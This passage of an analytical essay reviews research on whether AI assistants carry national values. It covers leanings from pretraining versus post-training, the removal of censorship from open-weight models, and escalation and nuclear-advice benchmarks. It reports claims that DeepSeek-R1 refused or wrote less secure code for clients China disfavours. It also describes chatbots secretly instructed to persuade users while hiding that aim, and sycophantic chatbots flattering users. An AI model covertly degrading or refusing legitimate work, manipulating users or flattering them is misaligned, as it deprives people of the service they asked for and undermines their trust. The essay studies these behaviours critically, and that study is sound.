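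A combined explanation is that a model learns its associations from pretraining text, post-training determines which of them it expresses, and the prompt language shifts the result. Both papers provide some support for this.

In Bladon and Bent's data, all seven base models moved towards China when the prompt changed from English to Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81. The shift presumably came from pretraining text, because these models, except perhaps GLM's, had not yet gone through post-training. It is small next to Qwen's change of 3.06. Part of it may also come from the test, because the researchers had Claude translate the disputes into the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and that style alone might evoke official associations.

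Waight and colleagues found that post-training can change the effect that text has on a model's answers. In a variant of the Llama experiment, they translated the post-training examples into Chinese and changed nothing else. The same scripted news then produced a weaker leaning in the answers, although the examples had nothing to do with making the model neutral about China.

The effect of prompt language is harder to explain. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven finished models further towards China, Mistral most of all, but chance could easily produce this result. Qwen moved the other way, from +2.91 in English to +1.92 in Chinese, whereas an account based only on pretraining text would have predicted a rise. Bladon and Bent suggest that Qwen was already so favourable to China in English that Chinese prompts could add nothing, which would explain why the score didn't rise but not why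 it fell.

Mistral's score on France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French, which Bladon and Bent treat as a sign that a model's home language can activate loyalty to its maker's country. The simpler reading is that the language of a story tends to improve a model's view of the country where it is spoken. Six of the seven models scored above zero on France when prompted in French, Google's Gemma scored higher than Mistral, and Chinese prompts also affected Mistral. Only the size of Mistral's shift stands out, and the English score it starts from rests on 9% of the probability.

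The combined explanation would also explain two earlier findings that seem to conflict. Pan and Xu found that the developer's country affected political refusals much more than the prompt language did, while in the survey of moral values the language mattered more. If Chinese developers use post-training to control answers about dissidents but not about divorce, the answers about divorce would stay closer to the pretraining text. But this explanation has three adjustable parts, so it can fit almost any result, and nobody has tested it directly yet.

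### An experiment that would separate them

A direct test would vary both the training text and the post-training. Researchers would train two copies of a base model, one with state-coordinated articles and the other with the same amount of unscripted Chinese news. They would then post-train each copy in two ways, once on answers chosen by people who favour the Chinese government's position and once on balanced answers. They would test the two base models and the four finished models in Chinese and in English.

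If only the text mattered, the two base models would differ, and the difference would stay about the same under either kind of post-training. If only post-training mattered, the two base models would give the same answers, and so would finished models with the same post-training. If the combined explanation were right, the scripted articles would matter more under one kind of post-training than under the other.

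The test would have to work equally well on base and finished models. The researchers could achieve this by giving the model the start of a news story, rather than asking it to choose a lettered answer. They would then compare the probabilities of two endings, one that favours the government and one that criticises it.

Pretraining a large model twice would be very expensive, and few developers publish enough for outsiders to run a cheaper version of the experiment. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes *OLMo 3*, is one of the exceptions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined three models with open training text, and OLMo 3 was the only one for which the researchers could also get the post-training data and versions saved partway through training. OLMo 3's pretraining ends with a separate stage that takes about 10% of the computing. Researchers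 could add the Chinese articles in that stage without changing the rest, though the articles would again come late in training, as in the Llama experiment. OLMo 3 was also trained mostly on English, so they would first have to train it on a good deal of ordinary Chinese text.

Bladon and Bent propose a simpler test, running theirs on the saved versions of a model like OLMo. This would show at which step of post-training a leaning appears, but not what the pretraining text contributed, because that text would be the same for every version.

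### Removing a leaning from an open-weight model

Post-training is far cheaper than pretraining, so if a leaning arises during post-training, a company that dislikes it can download the model and train it further. Perplexity, an American search company, tried this in early 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. According to The Decoder, the original model responded with approved Communist Party messages when asked about topics that China censors. DeepSeek's own app has a filter that downloaded copies lack, so Perplexity only had to change what DeepSeek had trained into the model.

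Perplexity called its altered version R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The company tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human and AI judges to look for evasive or sanitised answers. In *R1 1776*, its public description of the model, Perplexity claims that the model gives "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" and reasons as well as before.

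*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), an independent study, introduced a way to find the subjects a model avoids without knowing them in advance. The method writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which can lead it to name topics it would otherwise refuse to discuss. Tests on Perplexity's model showed that *quantisation* could significantly change its behaviour. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, and it is supposed to leave the answers much the same. The paper concludes that this finding undermines claims to have removed censorship. It suggests that Perplexity's training suppressed some of the old behaviour without erasing it. Anyone who installs an altered model should test the exact version they plan to run, because the company that altered it may have tested a different one.

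Other groups have edited or removed the parameters most closely linked to censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes reports that the resulting models answer political questions without refusing and largely keep their scores on other tests. It concludes that R1's censorship is neither "a thin detachable mask on a neutral core" nor a permanent part of the model.

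Stopping a model from refusing questions is easier than correcting the content of its answers. Once a model will discuss a protest, what it says depends on the text it was trained on. If most of that text came from official scripts, the answer could be fluent but slanted. Perplexity's judges looked for sanitised answers as well as evasive ones, which helps detect slant but not how much weight a model gives each value. A city that ran an altered Chinese model could quickly find out whether it would discuss the taxi drivers' protests, but not whether it still gave security too much weight.

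A developer could also avoid Alibaba's post-training by starting from Qwen's base model, which scored close to neutral, and doing its own. The new assistant should then be free of the preference for China if Alibaba's post-training created it. But Bladon and Bent leave open whether the preference was already in the base model and post-training only brought it out, in which case another developer's post-training might do the same.

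## Whether national differences change advice and ordinary tasks

People mostly ask assistants for advice or for finished work, such as a translation or a computer program. Few ask how justifiable divorce is or what the assistant thinks of Xi Jinping. A leaning that appears in a questionnaire may not affect the assistant's advice or work, as the Swiss referendum votes suggested, and one that does may be hard for the user to notice. Researchers have looked for national differences in foreign-policy advice, translation and code, but hardly at all in advice on local decisions like the councillor's.

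### Advice in an international crisis

In foreign policy questions, the developer's own country is often one of the parties. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had specialists write 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances for *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. The researchers are from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, an American data company. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void because it wants the natural resources in the disputed area, and the model must advise it either to accept the border or to send in troops. Some scenarios also had a middle option, such as threatening force. The researchers put different countries in each role, which produced 66,473 questions.

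Five of the seven models were American, one was French and one, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, was Chinese. Qwen2 and two of the American models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of Meta's two Llama models, recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did, which are also American. The smaller Llama model chose force much more often than the larger one. Gemini often chose force when the only alternative was a non-forceful response, but when it could threaten force instead, it usually did that. The models didn't differ significantly on the other three subjects.

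The advice also depended on which country received it. In the two-option scenarios, Qwen2, Gemini and the small Llama recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or Britain. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The pattern appeared in the American models as well as the Chinese Qwen2, so it does not look like a Chinese bias.

CSIS has at times blamed Chinese models more than its own data justify. Its *Hawkish AI?*, on DeepSeek-V3, describes a hawkish tendency that DeepSeek shares with "other Chinese LLMs like Qwen2", but the results also put DeepSeek close to Gemini and the small Llama. The conference version of the benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), names those four models as the more escalatory group among the eight tested. Both Chinese models are in that group, which is some evidence for a national tendency, but any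 two given models would both land there about 21% of the time if nationality made no difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is newer and has a better balance of countries, with four American and four Chinese models. Specialists wrote its 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose anything from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The models that threatened or used nuclear weapons least and most often were both Chinese, Baidu's ERNIE (8% of answers) and Zhipu's GLM (23%).

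The arms control results are even harder to explain by nationality. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with agreements most often (72% and 69% of answers), while ERNIE and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated most often (59% and 56%). Each pair includes one Chinese and one American model. All eight models advised states against acquiring their own nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time.

How often a model changed its answer does follow nationality to some extent. The table shows the results when the researchers asked the same crisis question five times, shuffling the options each time.

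| Model | Developer's country | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 25% | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 31% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 37% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 47% | 17% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 72% | 13% |

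The three models that most often gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question are Chinese, but ERNIE, also Chinese, was about as consistent as Claude. About 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers were to questions that it answered differently at another time, so much of its apparent hawkishness may be noise rather than a value. An official who asked it one of those questions once could get either kind of advice.

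The country advised also mattered in this benchmark, but the pattern differed from the first. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, the lowest rate among the nine nuclear states. The two results don't contradict each other, since the first benchmark tested older models on conventional force. Some of the variation may be sensible. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

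CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, published in May 2026 before a summit between the two leaders, gave a more alarming account of this research. It said that DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios, and that DeepSeek and Qwen favoured the spread of nuclear weapons significantly more than other models did. The August paper, which shares two authors with the commentary, reports nuclear use below 2% for every model and no significant difference between any two models on the spread of weapons. The commentary mentions seven models and the paper covers eight, so they may describe different versions of the test. The paper is the better source because the researchers released its questions and answers. Jensen and colleagues decline in the paper to attribute the differences between models to the developer's country, which seems right.

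Both benchmarks were in English and made the models choose from a list, which can hide the advice a model would otherwise give. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a few arms control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time, as a human adviser might well do.

*Echoes of Power* (Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela, 2025) asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek 50 open-ended questions about world politics. Each model also predicted how far American and Chinese views would diverge on each question, and ChatGPT predicted strong or extreme divergence on 30. The two models' answers differed less than ChatGPT had predicted, even on whether Hong Kong is independent. However, DeepSeek's website blocked its answers to six questions, and the models themselves scored how much the remaining answers disagreed. The questions asked for explanations and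 opinions, so the study provides little evidence about advice.

### A recipe in the enemy's language

National differences would matter to many more people if they affected non-political tasks. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate English recipes into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. Each request was written in one of 17 languages. If a request in Ukrainian called for the aggressor's language, for example, the model had to decide who the aggressor was. Some recipes were for a national dish and others were for plain pancakes, which have no obvious nationality.

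Four models were Chinese (DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen), three were American (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini) and one was French (Mistral). The researchers repeated each request ten times, which produced 15,680 answers, and had GPT-4o classify them. The study is smaller than that total suggests, because the researchers used a setting that minimises randomness, so the ten repeats would often be nearly identical.

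The eight models often chose the same language to translate into. All of them chose Russian for requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, and Arabic for requests in Hebrew. Russian was the most common language other than English for almost every model and framing word. No model defaulted to its developer's language, so the Chinese models did not treat China as the default neighbour or enemy.

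The models differed more in how willing they were to guess which language to translate into. Gorovaia and colleagues counted the different pairs of request language and translation language that each model produced. Claude produced 11 and GPT-5 25, while the Chinese models produced between 35 and 42. Gemini produced 39, within the Chinese models' range. Claude and GPT-5 also asked the user which language to use more often than the other models did.

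The Chinese models also resembled one another in which languages they chose. On a distance measure where 0 means identical patterns, they averaged 0.12 for "aggressor" and 0.13 for "enemy". This is the study's best evidence for a national cluster. However, when GPT-5 did translate, its choices were closer to the Chinese models' than to those of the other American models. Mistral's choices differed most from those of the other models. With "aggressor", it sometimes translated Spanish and Portuguese requests into Russian, and with "coloniser" it almost stopped translating.

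Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM were among the four models that explained their choice most often, usually by mentioning a conflict. Of the Chinese models, only Qwen rarely explained its choice, so the detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that Chinese models settle the question "silently". Gorovaia and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and ran no significance tests. They also can't distinguish a French pattern from a Mistral pattern, because Mistral was the only French developer included.

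A request like this is also unusual, because someone who wants a recipe in Russian will normally ask for Russian. The study shows that models make political guesses when a task forces them to, and that some ask the user first. It didn't compare how well the models translated once they had picked a language, so it gives no reason to think that a Chinese assistant would translate a hummus recipe differently from an American one if the user named the language.

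### Code for unwelcome clients

Giving a disfavoured user a worse product would be more serious than making a strange guess. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure programs when the system prompt mentioned a client that the Chinese government dislikes. CrowdStrike, an American computer security company, benefits when businesses worry about insecure code, which is a reason to examine its method closely but not to dismiss the result.

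The company chose 50 coding tasks, such as handling a payment or querying a database, and added a description of the client to the system prompt. The client might be a financial institution in Tibet or a group run by Uyghurs. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions, including one with no client, and ran every task five times for each. It used the downloadable model, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have affected the answers. An AI judge then rated each program's security. The judge identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 programs that a person also checked.

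When no client was named, 19% of DeepSeek's programs were vulnerable. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives a comparable figure of 16% for a Western open model. DeepSeek's figure rose to 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

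The 19% may be the wrong figure to compare with the 27.2%, because industrial control systems could be harder to program securely wherever they are. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a Tom's Hardware article that describes earlier coverage of CrowdStrike's tests, reports that 22.8% of programs for an industrial control system had flaws when the prompt named no group. Each description produced 250 programs, so 27.2% would be 68 vulnerable programs and 22.8% would be 57. If both figures come from the same test, mentioning Tibet added only 11 vulnerable programs, which could easily be chance.

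CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, had statistically significant effects. It lists all its client descriptions but gives results for very few. Among 120 descriptions, some would look bad by chance alone.

The refusals are stronger evidence because the gap is too large to depend on an AI judge's view of what counts as secure. DeepSeek refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some cases its intermediate reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its final answer was a one-line refusal. These refusals resemble the ones Pan and Xu measured for political questions, except that here the user only wanted a program.

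DeepSeek may be reacting to clients it associates with wrongdoing, not only to enemies of the Chinese state. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reports that it refused 61% of requests for code intended for Islamic State, and Tom's Hardware gives a flaw rate of 42.1% for the programs it did write for that group. Most governments would welcome Islamic State having bad software, but treating Falun Gong in a similar way is distinctively Chinese.

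CrowdStrike doesn't think DeepSeek trained its model to sabotage anyone's code. It suggests that training on the Party's positions may have given words like "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. Alternatively, the model may have learned from weaker examples of code connected with the regions involved, in which case politics would not be the cause.

No independent group seems to have reproduced the result. On the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz describes a failed attempt in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, but adds that the approach may have been at fault. The claim about insecure code is therefore best treated as unconfirmed, and it concerns one model from January 2025.

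Official positions can also appear in written work when nobody asked for them. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, reports how Chinese models answered questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to the Chinese Communist Party's messages in about one in three answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. Some answers left out the other country altogether. A parliamentary researcher who asked for a briefing on a minority in her own country could instead get a defence of China's policy towards minorities, which would be useless to her even though she would probably notice the change of subject.

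### Innovation against harmony, harmony against security

None of this shows how an assistant would weigh a new industry against people's livelihoods. One scenario in the first CSIS benchmark comes close. Two countries are negotiating a trade deal that would make cars cheaper, but unions in one of them fear that jobs will move abroad, and the model must advise the government to join or reject the deal. The researchers counted joining as "cooperative" and combined the results with those from 99 other scenarios about agreements. The models did not differ significantly across that set, but the combined figure doesn't show how much weight any of them gave to the workers.

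No published study appears to have tested innovation, harmony and security against one another in advice from several countries' assistants, so the idea that American assistants favour innovation, Chinese ones harmony and some third country's security is a guess. The study of ten models' priorities, discussed earlier, did put basic values such as security and tradition in conflict, but a national comparison would need several developers from each country. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard has models choose between people, companies and countries, not between policies. Anthropic has counted the values that Claude expresses in real conversations, but data on one company's assistant cannot show differences between countries.

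### A test that could settle it

A suitable test would use pairs of dilemmas that state the relevant facts and differ in only one of them. For example, a port authority might ask whether to buy automated cranes that would move 20% more containers an hour and replace 300 dockers. The foreign manufacturer can connect to the cranes remotely in one version but not in the other. Each prompt also states how likely an intrusion is, so the assistants don't have to guess.

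The change in an assistant's advice between the versions measures how much security influences it. If an assistant recommends buying the cranes in 30% of answers when the manufacturer has access and in 80% when it doesn't, the effect of security is 50 percentage points. For an assistant that goes from 50% to 60%, the effect is 10 points. Comparing each assistant with itself largely cancels out any general tendency to recommend buying cranes or to oppose change.

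Other pairs would change a fact about innovation or harmony, which could separate the different meanings of those words. In the first version of one pair, the dockers' union has accepted the cranes in return for retraining, and in the second it is still objecting. In the first version of another, the union has accepted them after negotiating, and in the second it has gone quiet since the port dismissed its leader. An assistant that values agreement should treat these last two versions differently, while one that values only the absence of conflict would treat them alike.

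The assistants should give advice in their own words, as they would to a user, because choosing from a list of options would hide conditional answers. Every assistant should answer in several languages, including English, the developers' home languages and a language from none of their countries, such as Indonesian. Otherwise, differences between Chinese and American assistants could be due to the language they answered in. The researchers should translate all the answers into a single language and remove any mention of the developer, so that the raters can't tell which model wrote them. The raters should come from several countries and record what each answer recommends, what conditions it attaches and whether it is a refusal.

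The number of developers matters more than the number of answers. Suppose researchers test four Chinese and four American developers and give each a score for security. If nationality had no effect, all 70 ways of dividing the eight scores into two groups of four would be equally likely. In only two of them does one group have all four of the highest scores, so a complete separation would have a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03. With three developers per country, there are only 20 ways, and even a complete separation gives 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A hundred thousand more answers from the same six companies wouldn't change this. Five per country would be better still, because the groups could then overlap a little. (The calculation also assumes that the developers are independent, which is doubtful if several of them trained on one another's answers.)

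Such a test is feasible. With ten developers, three languages, 40 pairs of dilemmas and five answers to each dilemma, it would require 12,000 answers, a small fraction of the number in the nuclear benchmark. People could rate a sample of the answers to check an AI judge, which would rate the rest.

It would be evidence against a national effect if assistants from the same country differed from one another about as much as they differed from foreign ones, as the American and Chinese models did on arms control. A gap that disappeared once all the assistants answered in the same language would also be evidence against it, because the gap would then come from the prompt language rather than the developer. If a gap in one set of dilemmas vanished or reversed in a second set, that would suggest the first set was unusual.

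A small test can miss a real gap, so finding no significant gap would not show that none exists. The researchers should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter to someone taking the advice, perhaps 10 points. If the results ruled out a gap that large in either direction, a port authority choosing between a Chinese and an American assistant could set aside national values for this kind of decision and compare the products on other grounds.

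## Whether nations should have assistants with their own values

Governments are building and requiring national assistants without waiting for evidence that an assistant's nationality affects everyday advice. The case for doing so runs roughly as follows:

1. Assistants influence what people think.
2. Foreign assistants carry foreign values.
3. A people may govern its own culture.
4. So a nation may build its own assistant, or require its people to use one.

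### How much an assistant can change a user's mind

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans play a mayor who divides money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. The participants proposed a budget, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then revised it. For some participants, the researchers had secretly told the chatbot to lean liberal or conservative. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

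In a second task, people learned about obscure subjects such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife law of 1900. On subjects that liberals usually support, even the assistant that had not been told to take a side moved members of both parties toward the liberal position. People may have liked these policies once they knew what they were, or an assistant may be able to move opinion without being asked to.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate persuasion on a much larger scale, in almost 19,000 conversations. People in Britain rated how far they agreed with a policy, from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat. Elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and were paid to research them, moved people by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In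 a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21p, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also poor at telling which claims were accurate.

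Among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These experiments show that an assistant *can* influence people, but most of the chatbots had instructions to argue for a position. The councillor's assistant only gives one value more weight than another, so a single conversation with it would probably influence her less. However, she may use it every day for years, and neither study tested use over that long.

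### Do foreign assistants carry foreign values?

People may not discount what an assistant tells them just because it is foreign, which gives nations more reason to worry about its influence. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced a chatbot to 403 American adults as either American or Chinese. Both versions were GPT-4o and argued against each person's view of government surveillance or social media. Average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25.4 to 35.8 on a 100-point scale. People started out with less trust in the "Chinese" model's intentions, but the label made no detectable difference to how much their agreement rose. The study had no group that chatted about something neutral, so some of the rise may have nothing to do with persuasion.

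It is less clear whether a foreign assistant has foreign values to pass on. The survey studies found that Chinese and American models give similar answers about personal morality. Their political answers do differ, but only on some subjects, in some languages and in some versions of a product. *Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025) reports that 6.8% of DeepSeek-R1's answers in Simplified Chinese were labeled "propaganda", against 4.8% for an OpenAI model, and that the gap disappeared in English. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 diverged from a group of mostly Western models on questions sensitive in China but not on American politics. A copy of the same model hosted by Amazon didn't diverge on either.

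The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that a home-built assistant will carry home values. Some Chinese models, however, answer moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. Assistants described as home-built can also depend on foreign technology. Levy Daniel (2026), in *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?*, points out that Latam-GPT builds on Meta's Llama and uses Amazon's infrastructure, and that the chatbot its team made to collect training data runs on OpenAI's technology. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, reports that Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released an Arabic model in September 2026 that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built.

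### Who speaks for a nation?

The most widely accepted of the premises is that a people may govern its own culture. The two main United Nations human rights covenants of 1966 give all peoples the right to pursue their cultural development freely. Democracies routinely act on this premise by funding museums and writing school curricula, and France requires radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French. If a state may do this for songs, it seems odd to forbid it from doing the same for AI assistants, which talk to citizens about how to live.

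The right to an assistant with national values belongs to a people, but in practice a government exercises it. Suppose 55% of voters want robotaxis held back to protect taxi drivers' jobs, and an elected government funds an assistant that gives harmony a high weight. The other 45% can complain that their taxes pay for advice they reject, but they could say the same of a publicly funded museum, and they can vote the government out.

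Voters may ask an assistant about the government, so a government that chooses the assistant's values influences how voters will later judge it. Winning an election therefore gives a government less authority over an assistant's values than over where to build a bridge. Many democracies have addressed the same problem in public broadcasting by putting an independent board between ministers and the newsroom, and they could do the same for an assistant.

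An unelected government has a much weaker case than an elected one for an assistant with national values, because it can't show that its people authorised its decisions. It might still hold some values that most of them share. Survey evidence of this would support an assistant that reflects the population's values, but not one that follows the government line.

Defenders of national assistants rightly reply that the alternative isn't self-government either, since no voter in Chile or China chose the executives in San Francisco who decide how ChatGPT weighs security against innovation. But this shows only that the company has no right to decide for a people, not that an unelected ministry does. If neither can claim to speak for the public, there is a strong case for letting people choose among several assistants.

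### What Chinese users prefer

Some evidence suggests that Chinese users would pick a domestic assistant anyway. Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular users in Shanghai between January and March 2025, and 17 strongly preferred Chinese tools such as Doubao and DeepSeek, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*. Their reasons were rarely technical. A teacher said that using Doubao felt like "supporting our own team". An office worker wanted her data kept in China, where she would at least know who to complain to.

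Several of them also wanted a foreign assistant. A graduate student used DeepSeek because she feared that ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government, but she complained about her university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. A lawyer said that Chinese assistants answered questions about the government's shortcomings with templates that never mentioned a real flaw.

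Twenty people from one city, found through community contacts and an open call, can't represent China. The interviews also took place when DeepSeek had suddenly become famous and pride in it was probably highest, and some people may have been careful about praising foreign products to a stranger. The study also didn't ask whether the assistants shared their users' values, and someone can prefer a domestic product for its data storage while disliking its politics.

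A larger survey produced results consistent with the interviews. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, asked 405 people in mainland China, many of them students, about domestic and foreign assistants. On a five-point scale of emotional trust, DeepSeek scored 3.44 and ChatGPT 3.18. The gap was 0.43 points among people with high trust in government institutions and 0.09 among those with low trust. The preference for a domestic assistant therefore seems to depend partly on what people think of the state, so the government can't treat it as consent from the whole nation.

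These studies bear on the last step of the argument, which treats building an assistant and requiring its use as the same thing. Building one gives the student another option, while blocking the rest would take away the one she uses for complaints. The premises support building an assistant much better than they support requiring one. Building one needn't cost much either. Gordon reports that Votee, a Hong Kong company, trained a Cantonese model for around $250,000. The greater risk is that few people will use the assistant. Levy Daniel expects most Latin Americans to keep choosing the dominant foreign models.

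### Universal rights as a floor

Some critics would let nations choose different values for their assistants only if all assistants met a minimum standard. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". An assistant that denied the detention of Uyghurs would violate that standard no matter which country built it, but recommending a slower robotaxi rollout would not.

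Supporters of national assistants reply that someone has to interpret any minimum standard of universal rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions on speech that are necessary for national security or public order, and a Thai official could argue that a ban on insulting the king is one of them. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. If American companies decide what universal rights require, their assistants may in practice apply an American view of those rights.

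The reply works for disputed cases, such as satire, but not for the clearest ones. No plausible interpretation of public order requires an assistant to tell a prisoner's family that the prison does not exist. Since a minimum standard does not settle how to weigh innovation against harmony, a nation could accept one and still build its own assistant.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Other critics doubt that an assistant needs a single set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could represent many sets of values. The table applies them to the councillor's question of whether to allow driverless taxis next year. The example assumes a survey found that 50% of the city's residents want a phased rollout, 30% want open licensing and 20% want vetted suppliers only.

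| Form | What the model does | Answer to the councillor |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Gives every reasonable answer | Sets out the case for all three policies |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a perspective that someone has specified | Recommends vetted suppliers if she has told it to put security first |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Recommends a phased rollout in about half of all conversations, open licensing in 30% and vetting in 20% |

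In political science, the *Overton window* is the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.

Distributional pluralism is the easiest of these to measure. One simple method is to add up the absolute differences between the model's share and the population's share for each answer, then halve the total. A model that always recommends the phased rollout differs from the residents by 50, 30 and 20 points, so it scores 50, even though it always gives the most popular answer. A model that splits its recommendations 40–40–20 scores only 10. Sorensen and colleagues present evidence that ordinary post-training makes models worse on this kind of measure.

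A distributional model would be useful to a pollster testing survey questions, but the advice it gave the councillor would depend on chance. It would also repeat a cruel opinion in proportion to the share of the public that held it. The other two forms are stronger alternatives to a national assistant.

**Assistants that each user steers.** If users can decide how much weight their assistant gives each value, neither a ministry nor a foreign company has to decide for them. But people may steer towards flattery. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots validated users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did, and users trusted them more for it. Neighbours whose assistants confirm what they already think may also have less reason to argue with one another, and a defender of national culture could fairly regret that. Still, a user who has chosen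 a setting at least knows about it and can try another, whereas an assistant can be sycophantic without telling the user. A harder problem is that somebody must still choose the default and decide which settings to allow. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also treats adapting a model to a culture as steering, so a national assistant could be a steerable one whose settings the government controls.

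**A single assistant could present several reasonable views.** This suits people who worry about assistants influencing opinions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a small experiment with 83 people, in which 31% changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot and 59% after talking to one that always disagreed with them. This approach may not need much computing power, since *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do it. The strongest objection is that countries differ in which views they consider reasonable. A view of marriage that is ordinary in Stockholm may be unacceptable in Riyadh, and the reverse. The developer has to use one country's range of reasonable views everywhere, which exports its values, or use a different range in each country,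 which brings national assistants back. Balance is also hard to achieve. If the number of claims is what persuades people, an answer with twelve points for open licensing and three for each of the two alternatives isn't balanced, even if all eighteen are true.

### Openness instead of neutrality

Since full neutrality is probably out of reach, developers could tell users how they designed the assistant. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the effect of this kind of disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy and hide that aim. Without disclosure, the chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100. Labeling the chatbot as AI made no difference (13.1 points), presumably because nearly everyone already knew it was AI. When people also saw the chatbot's purpose and instructions,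 the shift fell to 6.3 points.

This is encouraging for fuller disclosure but awkward for the EU, whose AI Act has since August 2026 required chatbot providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. Even a brief warning may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning, and *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested warnings about a particular political slant. But in the mayor's budget experiment, people who noticed the bias were swayed as much as those who didn't. The warning experiments are better evidence, because the budget experiment didn't randomly assign people to notice the bias.

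Supporters of national assistants can answer that knowing about an influence doesn't remove it. Half the effect survived even when people had read the chatbot's instructions. A weight that an assistant picked up in training is also harder to disclose than a written instruction, because the developer may not know about it. A dishonest developer could also publish a misleading account. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* offers a partial remedy. Its method compares a model's answers with those of other models, so it doesn't require a neutral standard or rely on what the developer discloses. Openness also works well with national assistants, because citizens could read their state's published charter and test results for its assistant and object to them.

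### Exports and separate publics

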